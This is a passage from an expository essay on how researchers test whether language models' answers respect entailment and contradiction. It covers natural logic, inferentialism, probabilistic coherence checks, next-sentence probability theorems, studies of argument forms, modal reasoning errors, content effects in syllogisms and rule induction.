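2. Insert "not". "Stimpy is a dog" and "Stimpy is not a dog" are in negation. Since being a cat excludes being a dog, combining this edit with the first gives forward entailment: if Stimpy is a cat, then Stimpy is not a dog.
3. Replace "dog" with "poodle". "Dog" is the broader word, which would normally give reverse entailment, but "not" turns the relation around. If Stimpy is not a dog, then Stimpy is not a poodle.

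Two forward entailments in a row make another, so the first sentence entails the last.

For the third edit, the program has to determine that "not" applies to "poodle". Natural logic therefore relies on grammatical structure, in particular on which words affect which others. But this structure belongs to the sentences we compare, so we can use it to work out that a model's answer follows from its premises without supposing that the model's internal states share it.

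In 2009, the program got 70% of the problems right on a test suite called FraCaS. Its method tends to lose information as the edits accumulate. If x excludes y and y excludes z, for example, x and z might be equivalent, unrelated or incompatible. When MacCartney and Manning combined relations at random, they reached a result that conveyed no information after an average of only five combinations. The program also infers each conclusion from a single premise, so it has no obvious way to combine the two premises about Jane and John.

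The method also misses some relations between single sentences. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) gives the example of "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat", which the method classifies as independent. If the second sentence means that no dog eats, exactly one of them must be true. The paper extends natural logic with rules that compare two quantifiers at once, such as "some" and "every".

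### Do language models fit inferentialism?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories that define meaning by truth. Nobody programs a language model with rules of logic. It learns from its training text to infer "A is a fruit" from "A is an apple", and Arai and Tsugawa think it does so without the further premise that all apples are fruit. They regard this as material inference and think that any formal logic in a model's outputs is a by-product of such learning.

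But training could produce a logical rule that nobody wrote, and a model might also use the general premise about apples without stating it. So Arai and Tsugawa's conclusion that models don't infer by formal logic is a claim about internal processes, and it needs evidence from inside the model. They show one internal measurement, in which the attention mechanism of BERT, an early model, links "it" to "that" and "pig" in the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy". This is evidence about how BERT handles pronouns, but not much evidence about how it gets from premises to a conclusion.

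Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom's theory fits language models poorly in several places. Brandom identifies names by substitution. If we can swap "the morning star" and "the evening star" in a sentence, in either direction, without spoiling the inference, both expressions name the same thing. Language models don't identify names by such a test. Brandom's theory also deals with separate propositions, while a network computes with continuous numbers. This second mismatch matters only if the theory is meant to describe a model's internal states. If it describes relations among outputs, it applies to sentences, which are already separate.

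Other critics think language models are not the kind of thing the theory applies to. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), inferentialism requires agents who can make commitments, justify them and take responsibility for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes models as producing candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, while humans decide what those moves count for. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that people already hold models to norms when they rate replies during training, since a bad rating works as a kind of sanction.

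An output-level explanation doesn't depend on who is right about this. Even if human practice settles which implications are good, a model's answers could still depend on those implications. Whether the answers mean anything is a separate question. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's inputs and outputs conform to the rules for "and", but still denies that the outputs have meaning.

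### New sentences

The most serious difficulty for such a theory is that people and language models can deal with sentences they have never seen. Our judgements about the four sentences don't determine what follows from a fifth, such as "The path is wet". Adding it would raise the number of implications with no sentence on both sides from 3⁴ = 81 to 3⁵ = 243. With 20 sentences, there would be about 3.5 billion, and someone would have to judge each one.

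Another problem is that an implication can be missing from a finite list even if the expert never rejected it. Allen's dialogue system records an implication whenever the expert agrees that some statements conflict. Allen tried it with an expert on a standard for recording where data comes from and obtained nine implications among 19 statements. Software then found that adding a premise defeated some of these implications, and Allen matches these defeats to decisions the standard's designers had made. But the software counts an implication among the original statements as bad unless it is on the list or has the same sentence on both sides. The implications with the added premise therefore failed only because they were not on the list. The expert may never have considered the added premise a reason for doubt.

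The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection to inferentialism, which Arai and Tsugawa discuss. Suppose people infer "it is dangerous" from "it is a brown cow", but not from "it is brown" or "it is a cow". If this inference is part of what "brown cow" means, then the meaning of the phrase doesn't come only from the meanings of its words, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand a new phrase. Fodor and Lepore thought that if brown cows are dangerous, this is a fact about cows and has nothing to do with meaning.

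Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model can't distinguish facts about meaning from facts about the world, since it receives both as text, and that W. V. Quine had already questioned the distinction. They conclude that language is only "quasi-compositional", so the meaning of a phrase depends partly on its words and partly on how people have used it. This weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection, but it makes new sentences harder to explain. If past inferences about brown cows are part of the meaning of "brown cow", we can't work out what follows from a new phrase from its words alone.

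Hlobil and Brandom's theory handles logical words well. What follows from "not A" or "if A then B" depends only on the implications among simpler sentences, so judgements about four sentences determine what follows from infinitely many others. For example, the sentence "If the street is not wet, then either it is not raining or the street has a roof over it" follows without any premises, because it would be incoherent to accept that it is raining while rejecting both that the street is wet and that it has a roof over it. The theory can also handle a new word if someone defines it. If "blimmed" means "neither wet nor dry", a blimmed street is not wet. But the rules don't help with a new sentence like "The path is wet", which has no logical words and no definition.

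To cover such sentences, we need rules that apply to kinds of sentences. An experimental extension of Allen's software has seven types of rule. A rule of one type makes "x is a mammal" follow from "x is a cat" for every name x, so with 1,000 names it replaces 1,000 separate implications. A rule of another type makes "x is a cat" incompatible with "x is a dog". We could also write one rule that makes "B is to the right of A" follow from "A is to the left of B" for any A and B.

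*MonaLog* (2019) describes a program that uses natural logic to generate new sentences. Given "every dog barks", such a program could replace "dog" with the narrower "brown dog", or "barks" with the broader "makes a noise", then repeat the process on the results. It could also change "some dog barks" to "no dog barks", which contradicts it.

All these rules divide sentences into parts, such as names and predicates, so the theory can cover new sentences only by bringing back some of the structure it began without. That structure lets us make definite predictions about untested sentences, and a model's answers can prove them wrong. The rules still have to start from relations between particular words, and MacCartney and Manning point out that some of these require knowledge of the world. Skiing excludes sleeping, for example, but not talking. Exceptions are also a problem, since a rule that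 things get wet when it rains on them would have to allow for roofs, umbrellas and tarpaulins.

Rules about sentences also cannot explain how a model conforms to them. If a model handles "The path is wet" as well as it handles "The street is wet", one rule may describe both successes, but it does not explain why the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked the same question about systematic thought.

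## Measuring entailment and contradiction in output probabilities

Rules about sentences can predict which sentences a model should accept together, but a model accepts sentences to varying degrees. It might give a probability of 0.90 to "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and 0.95 to "Jane is not watching a show". Probability theory determines which probabilities for "John is reading a book" are consistent with those two, so researchers can use the model's outputs alone to check whether its answers respect entailment.

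### Coherence conditions

A set of probabilities is coherent if one assignment of probabilities to the possible cases could produce all of them. Two conditions follow:

- The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, because exactly one of the two is true.
- If one sentence entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, because it is true in every case where the first is true.

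The argument about Jane and John has two premises, the first with a 0.10 chance of being false and the second with a 0.05 chance. The chance that at least one is false is at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the chance that both are true is at least 0.85. Whenever both are true, John is reading a book, so the model should give "John is reading a book" a probability of at least 0.85. An answer of 0.60 is 0.25 below that minimum. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) treats the two steps of this derivation as separate laws, one about conjunctions and one about entailment.

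In this example the probability also has a maximum. "John is reading a book" entails "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book", so it can't be more probable than 0.90. Any answer between 0.85 and 0.90 is coherent.

Betting at incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. Suppose a bettor treats the model's probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true. The bettor buys tickets on the two premises for $0.90 and $0.95 and sells a ticket on the conclusion for $0.60, for a net outlay of $1.25. If John is reading and Jane isn't watching, the bettor collects $2 and pays out $1. If John isn't reading, the bettor collects $1 and pays out nothing. If John is reading and Jane is watching, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. The bettor therefore gets back at most $1 and loses at least $0.25, which equals the shortfall.

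The minimum probability that coherence requires for the conclusion falls as uncertain premises are added. With twenty premises at 0.95 each, the chances of error add up to 1, so the minimum is 0. The check is therefore most useful for short arguments whose premises the model assigns high probability.

The toy system from the first section can't give incoherent answers, because it computes each one by adding numbers from the same set of four. A system that stored "P or Q" as an inner sentence with its own confidence number could easily give incoherent answers. So whether a system's answers are coherent isn't evidence for or against internal logical forms.

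### Probably true and probably next

A language model estimates how likely a sentence is to come next in a text, which is different from how likely the sentence is to be true. For instance, "John is reading a book" entails "John is reading a book or the moon is made of cheese". The longer sentence is at least as likely to be true, but people are much less likely to write it. The probabilities that a sentence or its negation will come next also don't add up to 1, because many other sentences could come next instead.

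Researchers who want the probability that a sentence is true therefore have to prompt the model with a question about it. They can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, as Wang and Shi did, or request a numerical probability. The next-token probabilities and the number the model writes are both substitutes for the probability that the sentence is true, and they can differ.

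### A theorem about redundant sentences

The probability that someone writes a sentence can still carry information about entailment, because what people write depends on what they believe and what they have already said. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*.

They began with imaginary speakers who choose each sentence at random from all those they believe. Everyone who writes x believes x. If x entails y, they all believe y too, so they are as likely to write y next as to repeat x. If x doesn't entail y, some of them don't believe y and never write it, so y follows x less often than x follows itself. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y.

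Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem is about "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability that such a speaker writes a text is proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information the text gives a listener about what the speaker believes, α is how much the speaker cares about being informative, and c is a penalty on the text, such as for its length. The listener fully absorbs each sentence the first time, so repeating it adds no information.

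If $ stands for the end of the text, the test for whether x entails y is:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Each side of the equation compares how often speakers write y with how often they stop. On the right side, they have just written y, so repeating it adds no information, and the ratio depends only on the cost of y. If x entails y, writing y after x adds no information either, so the two sides are equal. Suppose the cost of y is 5 units higher than the cost of stopping. The right side is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and the left side is the same if x entails y. If y instead adds 3 units of information to x, the left side rises to e⁻², or about 0.14.

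An erratum later qualified the theorem, because the two sides can also be equal when y almost contradicts x. Suppose y is false in 99% of the situations where x is true, so speakers never write it there. In the remaining 1%, y is so informative that speakers are 100 times as likely to write it as they would be if it were redundant. On average, y then follows x as often as a redundant sentence would.

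The theorem applies to an ideal model that has learned the true probability of every text. Merrill and colleagues calculated that if the probabilities were estimated by counting sentences, comparing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and comparing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test needs p(yy), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. Such text is rare, so training does little to make a model's estimate of p(yy) accurate. In a simulation with three possible situations and seven sentences, the test did distinguish entailed pairs from others, using a simple model that predicted each sentence from the previous two.

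An earlier experiment had less encouraging results. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small networks on logical formulas. In some cases they used only formulas that could be true, or only formulas that were informative. Only one network, trained on text that listed which parts of each formula were true, completely separated its vectors for "and" and "or". The other networks separated them only partly. But a network's outputs could treat "and" and "or" differently even if its vectors for the individual words didn't separate them.

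### The test on real text

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on twelve language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences already labelled for entailment. They computed a score by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left. The theory predicts a score near zero when x entails y and a higher score when it doesn't.

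In general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailed sentences from the others better than chance, but entailed sentences had higher scores, the opposite of what was predicted. This reversed pattern was clearer in models that were better at predicting text, so it probably wasn't just noise. The original prediction did better for pairs with "and" or "or", such as "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia", and mostly did better for pairs about numbers too.

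One reason may be that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers, who avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues checked sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources and found that 0.24% to 1.88% of them, depending on the source, were entailed by the five sentences before them. They estimated that Gricean speakers would write such a sentence less than once in 10,000 sentences. About 44% of the examples repeated something, as when a reviewer annoyed to find a lemon in a beer added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

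Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves in case a listener missed something, writing x several times before y should remove the need, and the original test should then work. The 2024 experiments included this version, and the result was still reversed. A more promising explanation is that x can make y easier to understand, which reduces the effort of writing y. Someone who writes that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and that Jane isn't watching, probably did so to conclude that John is reading. That conclusion is then likely to come next because the premises entail it. "I saw James" doesn't prepare the reader for "I saw James or Olivia", since Olivia is new, and this might be why the original test works better there.

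The explanation is tentative, and the models may also misestimate some of the probabilities. Either way, next-sentence probabilities contain information about entailment, but to use it we have to know whether people tend to state or omit that kind of conclusion.

### Meaning as a distribution of continuations

*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) compares what a model might write after each of two sentences. It represents a sentence's meaning, for a given model, by the scores the model gives every possible continuation. A continuation's score is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so longer continuations don't automatically score lower.

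Checking every possible continuation is impossible, so the method samples 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens after each sentence, then scores all 40 after both sentences. The distance between the sentences is the average absolute difference between the logarithms of each continuation's two scores. A continuation that scores 0.30 after one sentence and 0.15 after the other contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. Distances from Falcon-7B, a small open model, agreed fairly well with people's ratings of sentence similarity, with an average correlation of about 0.66 across seven sets of sentence pairs.

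Distance is the same in both directions, whereas entailment usually isn't. To find its direction, Liu and colleagues check whether one sentence's continuations are contained in the other's. "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", and whatever follows from the second sentence also follows from the first. A continuation such as "Therefore, I can't sleep" suits both. A remark about Cody suits only the first. Suppose the scores are as follows:

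| Continuation | After "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" | After "A dog is barking" | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore, I can't sleep. | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cody wants his dinner. | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The lower scores represent what the two sentences have in common. They match the scores for "A dog is barking" exactly, but differ from the scores for the sentence about Cody by an average of (0 + ln 4)/2, or about 0.69. The test therefore gives the correct result, that the sentence about Cody entails "A dog is barking."

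On pairs where one sentence was known to entail the other, the method beat random guessing by 15.7% and a simpler comparison of likelihoods by 9.3%. It assumes that one sentence entails the other and only finds which, so it can't show whether the premises about Jane and John entail anything about John. Continuations also depend on style as well as meaning. The wordier version of "P or Q" from the first section, with its three negations, means the same as the original, but a model might continue it like a logic exercise.

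Even so, this is a way to describe what a sentence means to a model without referring to its activations. Liu and colleagues think their results support the idea that a model can represent sentences meaningfully even without explicit representations of them in its activations.

### How coherent are models' judgments?

Several measurements from 2026 were made by asking models directly how probable it is that a statement is true. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For 100 of them, the task was to say whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, that it did not. This produced 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

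The tests used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with its reasoning mode turned off. Qwen's answers were measured both from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first token and from probabilities it wrote out.

| | Average distance from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both answers above or both below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
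| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 32 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 200 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 57 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, going by its first token. Jev did much better, but its errors were still about five times as large as random variation in its answers would explain. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the condition on negations almost perfectly.

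Feng tested 21 small, openly available models that, like Jev, return probabilities. The tests cover 50 laws, and a model passes a test if its probabilities are within 0.05 of satisfying the law. Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. Models did worst on the negation laws, where none scored above 32.5. When a question began with "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", its probability and that of the original question added up to 1 in only 7% of cases on average.

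Feng also scored a reference system that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. It got 89.4 for coherence, higher than any of the models, although only 39.8% of its answers were correct. It would also pass our test about John, because if each premise gets 0.5, the minimum for the conclusion is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. So coherence by itself doesn't show that a model is responding to what its premises entail.

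*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests a harder condition on stronger models. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations and compared each model's answer for the overall chance with the value calculated from its other answers.

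GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculated answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Less coherent models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence used words like "usually" and the claim was a conjunction of several others. Spending more tokens reasoning about the same question made no detectable difference.

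Other researchers apply such conditions to ordinary next-token probabilities. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), for example, covers negation, implication and mutually exclusive categories using simple facts, like the fact that a golden retriever is a dog.

### What a violation shows

If a model gives the premises about Jane and John probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, and the conclusion 0.60, at least one answer must be wrong, because the correct probabilities are coherent. The three errors must add up to at least 0.25. The violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, since 0.60 could be right and the model too confident about a premise. In Potash's experiment, when a model's direct and calculated estimates disagreed widely, the calculated one was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct one was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

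The cause is also uncertain. The model may have no settled opinion about John, it may have failed to infer what its other opinions entail, or the way the questions are asked may distort its opinion. Rewording the questions can help distinguish these possibilities.

If the model's incoherence comes from unstable answers, it should vary between wordings with the same meaning. Suppose we ask for the probability that John is reading a book and the probability that he isn't, in three different wordings, and the sums differ from 1 by +0.20, −0.10 and −0.10. The average difference is zero, so the model is unstable but has no consistent bias. Differences of +0.18, +0.20 and +0.22 would mean that the incoherence persists across wordings. Potash separated instability from persistent incoherence in this way, correcting for the noise that remains after averaging only three answers. Gemini and GLM were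 equally incoherent on a single wording, at 0.26 on a log-odds scale. But Gemini's persistent incoherence was 0.28, while GLM's was 0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging answers across several wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

A persistent violation can still come from how the model is questioned. Suppose that, without any bias toward "yes" or "no", a model would assign probabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 to the premises and 0.65 to the conclusion, exactly the minimum. If a bias toward "yes" adds 0.10 to every answer, we will measure 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75. The minimum is now 0.85, so the model appears to fall short by 0.10 although its unbiased probabilities are coherent. A bias toward "no" would lower the minimum by more than it lowers the conclusion's probability, and could hide a real shortfall.

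We can look for such a habit by asking whether it is false that John is reading a book and subtracting the answer from 1. With the same habit of saying "yes", the model would answer 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, which gives 0.55 for "John is reading a book". The average of 0.55 and 0.75 is 0.65, the probability the model would give without the habit. But models may also misunderstand "Is it false that", as Feng's results suggest, so a control that changes the wording without reversing the question is useful. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) includes one in a study of simulated people who revise their opinions after hearing from others. One version negates the claim and subtracts every probability in the prompt from 1, so 0.7 becomes 0.3. The control changes only the wording.

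At least part of the violation comes from how the probabilities are measured. Qwen's paired answers added up to 0.74 on average when measured by its first token, but 1.05 when measured by the probabilities it wrote out. Li and colleagues also replaced "the label is not X" with "the label is either Y or Z", which means the same when there are only three labels. By the first-token measure, Qwen still gave these statements too little probability, so the word "not" can't fully explain the violation.

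If a shortfall persists when we change the wording and method, faulty inference becomes a more likely explanation. But the model may be able to draw the inference and not have drawn it, because a question about John in a separate conversation doesn't mention Jane or the "or" sentence. We can test this by putting both premises in the message and asking again. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.98, the model can do disjunctive syllogism but had not applied it to its own opinions. If it stays at 0.60, the inference itself is more likely to be the problem, and researchers can examine it by testing one argument form at a time.

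## How well logical relations predict answers and written reasoning

Wang and Shi, whose experiment supplied the example of Jane and John, tested models on 24 argument forms. They started from four valid ones:

- P or Q; not P; so Q.
- P or Q; not Q; so P.
- If not P, then Q; not P; so Q. Logicians call this modus ponens.
- If not P, then Q; not Q; so P. Logicians call this modus tollens.

Exchanging the second premise and the conclusion turns each argument into a fallacy, such as "P or Q; Q; so not P". Wang and Shi wrote each of these eight arguments in three versions, one plain, one with "may" and one with "must", which makes 24 forms. They filled every form with the same 1,000 pairs of activities, producing 24,000 questions.

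### Valid arguments and fallacies

A model may be biased toward "Yes", so we compare how readily it gives that answer to valid arguments and to fallacies. We calculated the figures below from Wang and Shi's scores for disjunctive syllogism and the fallacy based on it, averaging over the plain, "may" and "must" versions. They show the share of probability that models gave to "Yes" and the share of people's answers that were "Yes".

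| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.963 | 0.243 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.606 | 0.118 | 0.488 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.877 | 0.566 | 0.311 |
| People | 0.691 | 0.406 | 0.285 |
| Phi-2 | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.035 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.444 | 0.792 | −0.348 |

Phi-2 gave "Yes" a higher probability than Llama 3 70B did on the valid arguments, but it gave "Yes" almost as much probability when the conclusion didn't follow, so entailment made very little difference to its answers. Llama 3 70B gave "Yes" less probability overall, but that probability depended much more on whether the conclusion followed. Llama 2 7B gave "Yes" more probability on the fallacy than on the valid arguments.

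Mixtral, the most sensitive of the ten open models to this pair of arguments, failed at modus tollens. It gave "Yes" an average of 0.023 on the valid argument and 0.187 on the fallacy made from it. So entailment may help explain why Mixtral answered that John is reading a book, but it can't explain its answers to modus tollens.

People also accepted many fallacies. They answered "Yes" 77.5% of the time to "If not P, then Q; Q; so not P", perhaps because in conversation "if" often suggests "only if".

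### Is it form or familiarity?

Models might simply do better on text that resembles what they have read. To test this, Wang and Shi measured each question's perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. On the valid arguments, models scored higher when perplexity was lower, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

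Wang and Shi then predicted the scores from perplexity, argument form, and the presence of "may" or "must". Leaving out any of these made the predictions significantly worse. Models did best on modus ponens, then disjunctive syllogism, then modus tollens. They also did best with "may", worse with neither word, and worst with "must". When Wang and Shi replaced the activities with nonsense, such as "Neva is balaring a montery", perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but the differences between forms largely remained.

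Logical form predicts answers in a way that the probability of the input doesn't. But every argument in this analysis was valid, so entailment can't explain why some were harder than others. Llama 2 70B scored 0.446 on disjunctive syllogism and 0.845 on modus ponens, although logic textbooks treat "P or Q" and "If not P, then Q" as equivalent. The difference must come from the sentences' wording or logical form.

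Familiarity could still be part of the reason. A question's perplexity depends on all its words, so it is a poor measure of how often people write arguments of that form. If training text contains many more examples of modus ponens than of modus tollens, that could explain the gap between them.

### "Might" and "must"

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models in 2024 on 20 ordinary examples of each argument form and on the versions about flugels. When the models had to answer immediately, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5% of the uncontroversial questions right. Writing out their reasoning first helped most models, and raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 74% to about 90%.

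Almost all the models made certain mistakes with "might" and "must". If your keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, it doesn't follow that they might be in both places at once, but the models accepted this inference. They also inferred from "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that "The keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs", which doesn't follow if you don't know which floor they are on.

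A more revealing mistake involves reasoning with "must". Suppose we know that a dog called Fido is either inside or in the garden, but not which. Then either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It is also not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. These two premises resemble those of a disjunctive syllogism, but they don't imply that Fido is inside, as many models concluded. When the second premise was instead that Fido might not be in the garden, those models correctly did not draw that conclusion.

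These answers are inconsistent, because the same models agreed that "might not" implies "not must". If "Fido might not be in the garden" implies "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden", and the second sentence leads to the conclusion, then the first does too. The GPT-4 models were inconsistent even when they wrote out their reasoning. Asking all three questions in one conversation didn't remove the inconsistency, and the answers depended heavily on the order of the questions.

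Holliday and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralize from ordinary disjunctive syllogism. The inference "P or must Q; not must Q; so P" has the same outward form as that syllogism, but the version with "might not" does not. In this case, the form of the sentences predicts the answer and entailment doesn't. A mechanism like Fodor's would make this mistake, but so would a network that had learned to associate that arrangement of words with a certain kind of answer. We therefore can't tell from the mistake whether the models had sentence-like internal states.

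On some conditionals, the models gave better answers than the simplest textbook logic would give. In that logic, "If it's raining, then it's not raining hard" implies "If it's raining hard, then it's not raining". Most models rejected this inference, as people do, and an experimenter who relied on the textbook rule would have marked them wrong.

These models are now more than two years old. OpenAI's o1, which came out after Holliday and colleagues submitted their paper, answered every plain question and every "may" question correctly in a sample of 2,000 from Wang and Shi's dataset. All its errors were on "must" questions, where it scored 77%. By late 2026, models were proving famous conjectures in mathematics. These proofs require long chains of valid steps, but mathematicians rarely need to reason about what might or must be true given what they know, so a model could be very good at proofs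 and still contradict itself in cases like the Fido example.

### Conclusions that are hard to believe

In stories about Jane, Fido and flugels, the conclusion is neither plausible nor implausible apart from the argument. When it is one or the other, a model's assessment of the argument often changes. Psychologists call this a content effect, and they found it in people long before anyone tested language models.

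*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests language models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a category. One is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." Its conclusion is absurd but follows from the premises, assuming that there are some canines. Another is "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines." Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

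They asked ten open models to judge whether each argument was valid. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the right answer this often when it had to reply at once:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues average the advantage of a true conclusion in valid arguments with the advantage of a false conclusion in invalid ones. Using unrounded figures, the average is ½ × (39.1 + 30.5) = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. A model that ignored believability would score 0, and one that judged only by believability would score 1.

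The effect was much smaller when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It fell to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length.

To encourage systems without this bias, the organizers of a 2026 competition divided each system's accuracy on 960 syllogisms by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). A system with a CE of 0 keeps its full accuracy, and one with a CE of 1 keeps only 59% of it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry built on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, which had a large content effect when it judged arguments itself. The team had the model translate the arguments into logical formulas and passed these to a theorem prover, whose result doesn't depend on what the terms mean. In a system like this, the logical forms that decide the answer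 are in the text the model writes.

Believability greatly affected Qwen2.5-32B's answers when it answered at once, so logical form alone doesn't explain them. But an output-level explanation can cite more than form. The model accepts many sentences that aren't in the question, such as "No dogs are cats", which is incompatible with the conclusion "Some dogs are cats". We can therefore explain its answer by two relations. The premises entail the conclusion, which favours "valid", and the model's background knowledge rules the conclusion out, which favours "invalid" even though it has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. This explanation predicts the most errors where the two relations conflict, and the table shows that pattern.

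Content effects also don't show that a model lacks a formal rule, because its knowledge of the world might interfere with a rule it has. The improvement with written reasoning fits this explanation, but it also fits a model that has no general rule and has learned from textbooks how to write out a syllogism.

### Learning rules from examples

Because errors in judging arguments might come from such interference, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested whether models can form a logically structured rule in the first place, a task that doesn't depend on judging arguments. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, they adapted an experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues that supporters of the language of thought hypothesis cite as evidence for it.

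In that experiment, people had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". In each round, they saw up to five objects of varying size, colour and shape, chose the wudsy ones and then learned the correct answers. After 25 rounds, they had seen about 75 objects. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The others compared an object with the rest of its group, as in "the only blue object". Loo and colleagues gave language models the same lists of objects as text, with phrases like "medium blue rectangle".

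The rival explanation is a computer model called a probabilistic language of thought. It starts with symbols for features and logical operators, combines them into possible rules, and updates the probability of each rule as examples arrive. It had previously matched people's learning better than any other model.

Loo and colleagues ran four experiments:

1. They tested ten language models on the task. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. For the comparative rules it managed 73.7%, and people 79.2%.
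2. They asked GPT-4 to state the rule before labelling each group. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. By the end it had found a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, whereas the probabilistic language of thought had done so in 82.4%.
3. They trained Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, to predict what proportion of people would call each object wudsy. On new lists it explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fitted them significantly better than the probabilistic language of thought. A version trained on the correct labels learned the rules well but explained only 57.6%.
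4. They repeated the training with 20 of the rules left out. Gemma predicted people's answers on those rules about as well as before. On rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, a notion that appeared in none of the 112, the training hardly helped.

Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that their models merely implement, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, the probabilistic language of thought. Such a network should make the same predictions and find the same rules as the symbolic model, but Gemma fitted people better and GPT-4 stated different rules. For "circle and not blue", for instance, GPT-4 gave "green or yellow circle". It often added features one by one to cover the examples, while the symbolic model found a shorter rule.

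This is a good argument against one particular theory, but it leaves open whether the networks use some other language of thought, as Loo and colleagues recognize. The networks might differ from the theory in their logical operators, in how they search for rules, or in both. We can't tell from the word "or" in a stated rule whether the model's operator is exactly the logician's. Loo and colleagues suggest that if having logical concepts is part of what it takes to have a language of thought, some language models qualify. Their training also adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights, more than 100 million numbers, so part of the good fit may come from flexibility. The rules left out in the fourth experiment make it hard to attribute all of the fit to flexibility.

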